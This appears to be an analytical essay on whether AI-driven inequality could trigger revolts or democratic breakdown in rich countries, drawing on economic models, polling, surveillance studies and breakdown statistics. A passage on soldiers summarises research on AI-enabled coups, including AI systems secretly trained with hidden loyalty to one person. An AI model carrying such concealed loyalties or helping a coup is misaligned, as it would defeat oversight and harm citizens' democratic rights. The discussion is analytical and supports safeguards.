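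The New Deal fits this argument fairly well. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the richest tenth of Americans received about 45 per cent of income in 1940, much the same as in the late 1920s. The share fell to about a third during the Second World War. Britain also fits if one looks at wealth, since the richest tenth still owned about nine-tenths of it just before the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini index of income inequality in England and Wales fell from 63 to 44 between 1871 and 1901, but the economic historian Charles Feinstein argued that the data are too weak to support so large a fall. In a later study of many countries, Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that democracy raised tax revenue but had no reliable effect on inequality.

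Scheidel's claim, however, is about incomes and wealth, and a country can avoid a revolution while remaining very unequal, as Britain did for most of a century. Reform there gave people a say in government, cheaper bread and eventually higher wages.

Other scholars dispute the claim itself. Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630 did not reduce inequality in northern Italy for long, which suggests that even a catastrophe makes a society more equal only under the right institutions. Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth became more equal in the West in the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and less because of wars and high taxes on the rich. Inequality also fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without a war, though Scheidel regards that fall as small and possibly temporary.

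Sweden is harder for Scheidel to explain. Its richest 1 per cent received about a fifth of income before the First World War and less than a tenth by 1950, although Sweden fought in neither world war. Scheidel argues that it still mobilised and raised taxes because it feared an invasion. If he is right, the fear of war was enough to reduce inequality in Sweden.

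## How AI could change the path from inequality to revolt

In an AI-driven inequality shock, AI would rapidly reduce the income or job prospects of many workers while the owners of capital and AI gained. This could happen while the economy was growing, and it could hit people who usually come through a slump fairly well. Mass revolt has been effective because economies need workers and rulers need soldiers who will obey them, and AI might reduce both needs.

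### Losing work during a boom

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that AI could put people out of work while output and profits soared, whereas in a depression output falls along with jobs. Voters would be furious at missing out on a boom, and the rich would have no losses of their own to make them more willing to compromise. Hall considers the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports the closest modern example, though it was far smaller.

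Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain how output could grow while workers' share of it collapsed. In their model, production needs physical machines and also thinking, which people or AI can supply. The income paid for thinking divides between the two like this:

people's share ÷ AI's share = [β ÷ (1 − β)] × (H ÷ A)^ω

H is the amount of human thinking, A is the amount of AI thinking, β is a fixed weight, and ω measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose β is one half and A grows from equal to H to 100 times H. If ω is −0.5, AI is mainly a tool that people use, the ratio of human to AI income rises from 1 to 10, and people receive 91 per cent of the income. If ω is 0.5, AI can do the job alone, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.1, and people receive 9 per cent.

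The same growth in AI can make workers scarce and well paid or almost superfluous, depending on ω, whose value nobody knows and which probably differs from task to task. Workers receiving nine per cent of a much larger total could still earn more than before, but inequality would rise sharply because the rest would go to the few people who own the capital and AI. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini indexes of 42 for income before taxes and benefits, 75 for wealth, and more than 90 for company shares.

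Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* summarises work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which suggests that the speed of automation also matters. If automation is slow enough, wages can rise for ever. If machines learn to do every task, wages collapse, and they can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in new workplaces and equipment. The economist Daniel Susskind replies that people may go on preferring human teachers and artists, and may insist on human doctors and politicians for moral reasons.

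A boom of this kind could still bankrupt the state. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment provided about 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's. If jobs disappeared, that revenue would fall just as more people needed help. A government could tax capital instead, but owners can move capital abroad. Turchin's index of political stress, described earlier, multiplies popular anger, elite rivalry and the state's financial trouble. On his theory, a government that taxed the boom would therefore face much less danger than one that didn't.

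### Who would lose work

Hall cites Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. Computer programmers, customer service staff and data entry clerks are among the workers most exposed to AI, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders have almost no exposure. Five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38 per cent of the working-age population. The first people to lose their jobs might therefore be young, urban, educated and mostly Democratic voters.

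Hall isn't sure of this. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla point out that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that a complex job is hard to automate completely even if AI does some of its tasks well. A simpler job with fewer tasks might be automated first.

Turchin thinks educated people who lose out to AI would be much more dangerous than the workers who lost out to earlier automation. He compares workers with American horses, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines replaced most workhorses. This had no political effect because horses have no social power. Men without degrees could vote, but he argues that they lacked leaders and organisation, so as their pay stagnated they could do little except support populists such as Donald Trump. People with advanced degrees have the skills and contacts to lead a movement themselves.

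He worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Law graduates' starting salaries cluster around two levels, with about a quarter near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

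Turchin writes that societies with too many frustrated graduates have usually ended up with a revolution or a civil war. His team's database can't establish this because it contains only crises, so it leaves out societies that had a surplus of graduates and stayed calm. By 2010, America's surplus of lawyers had grown for 40 years without producing a revolutionary movement. Turchin also accepts that the number of Americans in the age group most prone to unrest is now falling.

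Anger could spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs. Hall cites Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy partly by how people like them are doing. A nurse with a secure job might turn against the government because her son, a new computer science graduate, can't find work.

### Jobs and polls in late 2026

The American labour market in November 2026 was weaker than its 4.0 per cent unemployment rate suggests. The rate had fallen from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year, and that hourly pay rose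 by 3 per cent while prices rose by 3.7 per cent.

AI isn't the obvious explanation. Economists pointed to an ageing workforce and lower immigration, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions high interest rates and inflation. Recent graduates now have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But Hall notes that their rate overtook the average in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release.

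Hall predicts a real populist backlash, with demands for punitive laws, if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits the number is arbitrary, but he chose it because recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and a two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Those estimates come from times when jobs and output mostly fell together, so they may not apply if AI reduces employment while output grows.

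Hall reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute generally forecast unemployment of about 5 per cent. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected only 6 per cent in 2030 and in 2050. But that is two points above the rate in November 2026, so it would reach Hall's threshold.

The unemployment rate could also miss much of the damage, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 62 of every 100 adults are working or looking for work, and 4 per cent of those 62 are unemployed, so about 60 have jobs. If the number working or looking falls to 55 and unemployment rises to 6 per cent, about 52 have jobs. The number of people with jobs has fallen by about an eighth, while the unemployment rate has risen by only two points. In the economists' rapid scenario, forecasts of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about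 45 to 65 per cent.

Americans worried about AI but did not treat it as a major political issue. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, cites a survey in which seven in ten Americans thought AI would make it harder to find work. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant share saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. But according to Hall, at most 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important issue in an April 2026 Fox News poll. He also found that state bills on AI and work were modest and mostly dealt with worker monitoring and automated hiring and firing.

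### Attacks on AI targets

Some people have already turned to violence. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a series of attacks in Europe and the United States, and *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) examines two American cases from April 2026. The National (2026) reports a foiled plot in June.

| Date | Target | Reported motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | Mass surveillance and AI weapons |
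| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin, leaving 45,000 homes without electricity | Fossil fuels and data centres' use of power |
| April 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis city councillor | A local data centre |
| April 2026 | Home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in San Francisco | Fear that AI will cause human extinction |
| June 2026 | Martial arts event at the White House (foiled) | Data centres, among other things |

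None of the reported motives is a lost job. The attacks are evidence that AI makes some people angry enough to be violent, but not yet evidence that AI-driven inequality does. Lubrano thinks most attackers were lone individuals or small cells, and notes that nobody keeps a full database of such attacks, so it is hard to say how much they have increased.

When a program replaces a worker or refuses a benefit claim, it can be impossible to find a person who made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people then blame and target whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or the councillor who approved a data centre. He presents this as a framework and doesn't predict how much violence there will be.

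Larger groups are involved too. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters ransacked an AI lab in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. Many opponents have had more success through ordinary politics. More than 500 towns have restricted data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*.

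A wider uprising that begins over other grievances could also come to target AI. The Soufan Center (2025) notes that protesters in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access nationwide, although it was not an AI facility. The Center's analysts think people's beliefs about AI and jobs may matter more than AI's actual effect on jobs. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that links fear of technology with support for political violence among American adults. Fear may not be the cause, since people who already approve of political violence may be more fearful in general.

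### Robots, AI and votes

Earlier automation seems to have changed how people voted. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right.

The researchers first had to work out who had been exposed to robots. A man who lost his job in a car factory to a robot and now works as a security guard would look unexposed if judged by his current job. So they estimated what job each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on characteristics such as age and education. They combined this with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots. The link between exposure and voting remained after they accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural conservatism and competition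 from imports.

In the United States, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that Trump did better in 2016 in areas with more robots. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if robots had not spread further in the years before the election. The three states were so close that almost any influence could have decided them.

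AI has not had a clear effect of this kind so far. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there and at Oxford. The paper grouped workers by whether they valued their job mainly for its pay, the work itself, the company of others or its status. Within each group, people who expected AI to replace them were not significantly more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

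The estimates don't rule out a modest effect. Among people who value the work itself, the largest group, the odds of supporting such a party could plausibly be anywhere from 3 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher with each one-standard-deviation increase in expected threat.

The robot studies measured changes that had already happened in people's industries, while Jacobs measured expectations. Most of the people who expected AI to replace them still had jobs, and many were optimistic. Among those who valued the work itself and expected to be replaced, 44 per cent thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry. But people who expected AI to damage their whole industry were more likely, in Britain, to think that the political and economic system was "rigged". Jacobs warns that this may be because gloomy people expect the worst from both AI and politics.

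If AI does turn voters against the system, money may not win them back. Jacobs cites research by Jane Gingrich that suggests welfare payments did little to stop workers hurt by earlier automation from turning to populists, perhaps because they had lost status as well as income. In Jacobs's survey, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary to leave it.

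### The argument that people will lose their leverage

Unlike a populist election victory, which needs only votes, armed revolutions and unarmed uprisings depend on people's power to disrupt the state. Several writers think AI will remove that power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger "the intelligence curse" (2025), after the resource curse, the idea that governments with oil money neglect their people because they don't need their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human labour, and that AI could weaken this dependence without anyone planning it.

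Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay, puts the conditions for political power into a formula:

power = (violence or work) and coordination

A group has a say if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold work that the state needs. Medieval peasants grew the food, but they lived scattered and mostly couldn't read, so they couldn't act together. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but censorship and surveillance kept them from organising. People in modern democracies can both withhold work the state needs and act together.

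The full argument has five premises:

1. Rulers treat people tolerably partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. People can refuse to play these roles, and rulers know it.
3. AI will be able to do the work and the fighting.
4. AI will make it easier to find and stop people who organise.
5. Rulers who neither need nor fear their people will treat them worse.

The first two have good historical support. Machado fell in Cuba after a general strike, and Milošević fell after police in Belgrade ignored an order to shoot. The other three are predictions, and critics have reasonable doubts about each.

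### Can strikes still work?

Workers have recently won limits on AI by striking, because employers still needed them. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won rules on how studios could use AI in scripts. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment.

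Borretti's concern applies even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys. The new jobs might be in therapy, fitness, crafts and entertainment, where customers want a human. Most people would be employed, but their strikes wouldn't stop the food supply.

Services already make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, and French strikers can still bring the country to a halt. Borretti replies that office workers have been relying on lorry drivers and dockers to do this for them, and that their protection will end when AI drives the lorries. He doesn't much like this reply, because it means democracy could look healthy until shortly before it failed, which makes the theory hard to test in advance.

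A better objection is that adoption is slow. Growiec and colleagues take the possibility of full automation seriously, but they write that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses. Firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and power looms took decades to replace handloom weavers. In the meantime, workers who still have leverage can use it to win lasting protection.

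Partial automation could even give the remaining workers more leverage. Suppose a port replaces 950 of its 1,000 workers with machines. The 50 technicians who remain can now stop the whole port by themselves. But an employer can buy off 50 people much more cheaply than 1,000, and the 50 may care little about the 950 who have gone. Leverage that many workers once shared would then belong to a small, well-paid group. The engineers who run power grids and data centres could be in the same position.

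### Can soldiers still refuse?

Soldiers have stopped coups as well as saved uprisings by refusing to obey orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

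Coups have always needed many willing helpers, which has helped guard against them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this safeguard by letting a coup go ahead with very few. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train that loyalty into systems that appear to serve the government. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

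Armies still need people to supply, repair and command their machines, so the danger depends on how far automation goes. It also depends on how the machines are designed. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and they want several independent bodies to check it for hidden loyalties. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger barrier than a nervous conscript, but one that obeyed every order would be no barrier. In a democracy, voters can still influence which kind the army buys.

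### Surveillance after unrest

The best evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost three million government contracts with data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to go with it in the quarter after unrest in their area.

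It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. The researchers therefore looked at weather that tends to bring more people onto the streets, since the weather doesn't depend on what the local government has bought. In areas that had invested heavily in facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. They conclude that the technology suppressed protest, although they couldn't estimate precisely by how much. The firms that won the contracts also later produced more software for commercial customers, so repression helped to build the industry.

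Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that Chinese local governments that gained digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, but surveillance lets it arrest those opponents instead. This is some of the most direct support for the fifth premise, though it comes from a dictatorship and doesn't show how a democracy would use the same tools.

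People can still protest under surveillance. In November 2022 crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Police then traced and detained some of the participants. China's surveillance cameras may have made it harder to build a lasting movement from the protests.

Protesters can use AI too. In Belarus in 2020, an activist demonstrated software that could reveal the faces of masked riot police, who might be less willing to beat people if their neighbours could recognise them. During Kenya's protests of 2024, developers built chatbots that explained an unpopular tax bill and listed corruption cases against politicians. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after crowds stormed parliament. Cheap AI can also translate leaflets and draft legal complaints for movements with no money.

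These uses mostly help people learn and organise, while the government's tools help it find and arrest individuals. Better-informed protesters still have to meet somewhere, and the state usually owns the cameras and can demand phone records. AI probably helps an established dictatorship more than its opponents, but no one has compared the two effects directly. Unarmed uprisings were already failing more often after 2010, before most police forces had modern AI, so AI can't explain the start of that trend.

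### Would rulers still look after people?

Oil states are a partial test of whether governments neglect people they don't need. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 dictatorships with oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more autocratic.

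Democracies that found oil are a more relevant comparison for a rich country. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, with generous public services. Venezuela's oil boom helped Hugo Chávez dismantle a democracy with weaker institutions. In Qatar, where migrants do most of the work, the ruling family gives its citizens free health care and education but very little say in government. So rulers who don't need their people's labour may still keep them comfortable. But Qatar has few citizens and a lot of gas, and even its rulers have some reason to avoid discontent.

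Retired people also have very little economic leverage, yet they are among the most powerful voters in every Western country. Borretti considers this the most likely reason his prediction might fail. Democracies already give people a say whether or not the economy needs them, and the officials, judges and soldiers who run the system have reasons to keep it going. But pensioners have working relatives, soldiers among them, who expect to retire one day. It isn't clear how secure pensioners' position would be if hardly anyone worked.

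Voters could also use the power they have now to slow automation. The towns that have blocked data centres show how this might work locally. Hall expects that real job losses would bring calls to ban AI in some industries, give workers a veto over automation and tax AI companies heavily. Kulveit and his co-authors are less hopeful, because leaders would know that a country that held back could fall behind rivals that didn't.

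### Fewer revolts and possibly worse rule

If AI makes revolts less likely to succeed, fewer countries will get a worse regime through revolt. People could still end up worse off, because rulers would have less to fear. Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model, in which the poor rebel if they would be richer after a revolution, can illustrate this. The original version assumes that a revolution succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, that failed rebels are left with nothing, and that, as before, a revolution would destroy a share μ of national income. Then the smallest share of income that the rich can leave to everyone else without provoking a revolt is

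p × (1 − μ)

Assume that a revolution would destroy half of all income. If its chance of success, p, is 65 per cent, the success rate of unarmed campaigns in the 1990s, the rich must leave the others about 33 per cent of income to prevent it. At the 2010s rate of 34 per cent, they must leave 17 per cent. If AI cut the rate to 10 per cent, 5 per cent would be enough. The model is cruder than any real society, because its rich care only about money and its poor have no vote, but it shows why a country without revolts isn't necessarily well governed.

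The prospect of losing leverage could also make revolt more likely in the short run. In the earlier example of workers choosing between payments and the vote, a promise of money was worth 11.1 a year if the threat of revolution returned in one year out of five. If workers expect the threat never to return, the promise is worth only 10.4, compared with the 10 they earn without it and the 13 a revolution would give them. They would then have good reason to reject the money and revolt while they still could.

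A government that wanted to avoid this would need to offer something that is hard to take back. Growiec and colleagues discuss universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in the machines, and a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with profits. A shareholder has a legal claim that a welfare recipient may not have, but a ruler who no longer feared the courts or the public could take away either the shares or the income.

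In a democracy, the threat of mass resistance helps protect the vote, mostly without being carried out. South Korea's president withdrew his declaration of martial law in 2024 because members of parliament and protesters opposed him and soldiers were reluctant to enforce it. If the government had not needed soldiers and strikes could not hurt it, martial law might have lasted. The country would then have had a worse regime, measured by political freedom, but a count of revolts would have left it out because power was seized from above.

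## Estimating the risk for a rich democracy

A country can get a worse regime without a revolt, as might have happened in South Korea in 2024. An estimate of the danger after an economic shock therefore needs both the chance of a worse regime if people revolt and the chance if they don't.

### The chain as a calculation

The risk that runs through a revolt is the product of the three steps in the first section:

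risk through revolt = r × s × w

Here r is the chance that the shock leads to a revolt, s is the chance that the revolt takes power, and w is the chance that the result is worse. Two more inputs complete the picture. Let f be the chance that the regime gets worse after a failed revolt, and n the chance that it gets worse with no revolt at all. Then:

risk with a revolt = s × w + (1 − s) × f

total risk = r × (risk with a revolt) + (1 − r) × n

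Suppose a rich democracy suffers a severe shock, and "worse" means that it stops being a democracy within ten years. The most likely revolt in such a country is an electoral one. For this example only, a revolt begins when a populist becomes a serious contender for national office, and it takes power when the populist forms a government. All the inputs are invented: r is 50 per cent, s is 40 per cent, w is 15 per cent, f is 3 per cent and n is 2 per cent.

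The chance that a revolt occurs, succeeds and ends democracy is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15, or 3 per cent. If a revolt occurs, the risk to democracy is 7.8 per cent, which includes the risk from failed revolts. Without a revolt it is 2 per cent. Weighting these two cases by their probability gives an overall risk of 4.9 per cent. In this example a revolt roughly quadruples the risk, but democracy still survives more than nine times out of ten.

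Countries that revolt tend to be in worse trouble already, so the gap between 7.8 and 2 per cent probably overstates the effect of the revolt. If such a country would have faced a 5 per cent risk without a revolt, the revolt added 2.8 points rather than 5.8. A revolt could even reduce the risk if it frightened the government into reforms.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

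| Input | Low value | Total risk | High value | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, a revolt begins | 25% | 3.5% | 75% | 6.4% |
| s, it takes power | 20% | 3.7% | 60% | 6.1% |
| w, the result is worse | 1% | 2.1% | 50% | 11.9% |
| f, worse after a failed revolt | 1% | 4.3% | 6% | 5.8% |
| n, worse with no revolt | 0.4% | 4.1% | 6% | 6.9% |

Halving any input in r × s × w halves the answer, but w moves the total most because it is the hardest to estimate. Someone who thinks wealth protects a democracy almost completely might choose 1 per cent for w, while someone who thinks a populist victory is as dangerous as the fall of a dictatorship might choose 50 per cent.

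The estimate also depends on how "worse" is defined. If it means fewer civil liberties and political rights, as happened under about a third of Kyle and Mounk's populist governments, the risk of a worse regime through a successful revolt rises from 3 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

### Which past cases to use

Most of the disagreement about w is about which past cases resemble a rich democracy.

| Comparison group | What resembles a rich democracy | What differs | Fit |
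|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen dictatorships | Very little | They had no democracy to lose | Poor |
| Social revolutions | Anger about inequality | Mostly peasant societies with collapsing states | Very poor |
| Unarmed uprisings | Big cities, educated protesters | Mostly aimed at corrupt autocrats in middle-income countries | Poor for the outcome, fair for how coalitions behave |
| Elected populists | Voters change the government and the state keeps working | Many cases come from Latin America, few from rich countries | Best available |
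| Interwar democracies | Elections, mass parties, a severe slump | Much poorer, and many were new | Fair |
| Early industrial states | New machines destroyed livelihoods while owners prospered | Few people could vote | Good for the shock, poor for the politics |

Interwar Europe is probably the most misleading comparison, though also the most tempting. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao 2022) reports that dictators and occupying armies took over nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies in the two decades after Mussolini came to power. That figure includes countries that Germany invaded, such as Norway and the Netherlands, so it overstates how often democracies failed from within. Even so, in the paper's model, the yearly risk of breakdown was about 2 percentage points higher between the wars than it has been since.

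But these countries were much poorer. Przeworski and Limongi put Germany's income per person in 1933 at about $1,474 in 1985 prices, roughly a twelfth of the American figure for 1990. Many of the democracies were also young. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found that by Polity's measure, 73 per cent of democratic breakdowns since the nineteenth century happened in countries that had been democracies for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 in 2011 prices.

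The early industrial states have the opposite problem. Britain's handloom weavers suffered a shock close to AI-driven inequality, but they had no vote and so could not elect a populist. Their history is more useful for estimating r, the chance that such a shock leads to revolt, than for estimating w.

So it makes sense to use different groups for different steps, and to start with elected populists for the last one. Narrowing that group to rich countries would improve the fit but leave very few cases.

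### One monarchy in eight

Geddes and colleagues identified eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended after 1945. Democracy replaced the monarchy only in Nepal. The other seven countries were Egypt, Iraq, Yemen, Libya, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Iran.

The raw rate is 12.5 per cent, but eight cases are too few to take that at face value. A standard approach is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then update it with the cases. If k of n cases had the outcome, the estimate is:

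(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For the monarchies this is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 3 to 48 per cent by the same method. The record is therefore compatible with democracy following a fallen monarchy anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time.

Small, defensible changes in the method also move the estimate. Nepal's monarchy gave way to democracy in 1991, and again in 2006 after the king had taken back power. Counting endings instead of countries gives two out of nine, and an estimate of 27 per cent. We could also start by assuming that monarchies resemble other autocracies, about 45 per cent of which gave way to democracy. If that assumption counts for as much as ten real cases, the estimate is (1 + 4.5) ÷ (8 + 10), or 31 per cent.

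The range is probably also too narrow, because the formula treats the eight cases as independent, but the officers who overthrew the kings of Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969 were partly copying Egypt's 1952 coup.

Elected populists are a larger group. Eight of the 51 on the list by Funke and his co-authors became dictators, which gives an estimated risk of 17 per cent, with a range of about 8 to 28. If only five of them had governed countries as rich as today's United States, and none of the five had ended democracy, the estimate would be 14 per cent, with a range from almost 0 to 46. The range would be wider because five cases, even with no failures, provide less evidence than 51.

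### Income and the survival of democracies

The best reason for optimism about rich democracies comes from a much larger body of evidence. Przeworski and Limongi followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and recorded how often democracies fell at each income level. They excluded countries that got at least half their income from oil. The table uses 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. On this scale, Spain's income per person was $9,576 in 1990.

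| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly risk | Yearly risk after a year of zero or negative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 22% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 8% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% | 6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% | 3% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 0% (107 years) |

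The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before the army took over. Above that level, 32 democracies lived through a total of 736 years without a breakdown. Economic slumps were much more dangerous in poor democracies than in rich ones.

Przeworski and Limongi explain this as a choice between two options. Rival groups can accept election results and receive a share of national income, or fight to become dictators and try to take all of it. Extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, so there is less to gain from becoming a dictator in a rich country. A rich country also takes longer to replace what the fighting destroys.

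But history, rather than economic development, may be protecting these democracies. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue that historical differences between countries could have caused both wealth and democracy. They found that the link between the two disappears after controlling for lasting national differences. If they are right, a rich old democracy may still be safe because of its history, but getting richer would not make it safer.

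The threshold of $6,055 also has no special meaning. It is the income of Argentina, the richest democracy that had fallen by 1990, so by definition none had fallen above it, and later breakdowns can only raise it. When Turkey's democracy broke down between 2016 and 2018, the country was about 70 per cent richer than Argentina had been, according to Brownlee and Miao. Treisman's richest case is Hungary in 2018, at about $26,000 in 2011 prices, compared with about $55,000 for the United States that year.

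A record of no breakdowns doesn't mean there is no risk either. The formula used for the monarchies gives an estimated yearly risk of about 0.14 per cent for zero breakdowns in 736 years. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.4 per cent, which would add up to about 8 per cent over 20 years. For years that followed a slump in the richest group, the estimated yearly risk is 0.9 per cent, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 2.7 per cent.

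Brownlee and Miao reached a similar conclusion with data from 1920 to 2019. By their estimate, an average democracy has a 60 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years at an income of $5,000 per person, 75 per cent at $10,000, and 97 per cent at $20,000. The income figures exclude oil and similar rents. Since 2000, coups have become rarer and takeovers by elected leaders more common, and the two changes have roughly cancelled out.

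### One in 1.8 million

Some estimates of the risk are far smaller. Treisman's model predicts democratic breakdowns from a country's income, growth, years of democracy and past breakdowns, and from its neighbours' politics. Using the latest data he had for the United States, he estimated a yearly risk of 0.6 per cent with Freedom House's definition of a free country, 0.07 per cent with V-Dem's definition of democracy and 0.04 per cent with Polity's. With a fourth definition, based on whether elections are competitive and open to all adults, the estimate was 2 in 10 million.

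With the Polity data, he calculated that Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times the American risk in 2018. Without some of the weaker variables, it was 62 times. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 per cent in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's in 1972, and even that was only 11 per cent.

Adam Przeworski estimates an even lower risk, one in 1.8 million per year. His model uses income and the number of times power has changed hands between parties at elections, which by his count had happened 23 times in the United States. In the blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, Skeptonomics asks how anyone could measure such a tiny probability from about a hundred democracies.

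Nobody can check the model's figure directly. It comes from extending a curve far beyond the cases that produced it, and it assumes that the curve is right. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model doesn't apply to the United States today, and that the yearly risk is 1 per cent if it doesn't. The overall yearly risk is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. That is about 900 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

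Przeworski himself has lost confidence in it as a guide to current events. In February 2025, three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, he wrote in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (Przeworski 2025) that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening. He could not think of a precedent for an elected government changing the relation between state and society so radically.

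Treisman's broader forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted simple models to data up to 1999 and used them to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The model correctly predicted 22 failures under Polity's definition, but under V-Dem's it predicted 19 when there were 40. Adding growth and each country's democratic history raised the V-Dem prediction to 46. The models seem good at identifying which countries are fragile, but the choice of definition and variables can double the expected number of failures.

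### Rich democracies are weakening

V-Dem's latest figures show a decline in democracy in rich countries that a count of breakdowns misses. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the dividing line. Only 31 are liberal democracies, which have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as free elections. There were 45 in 2009.

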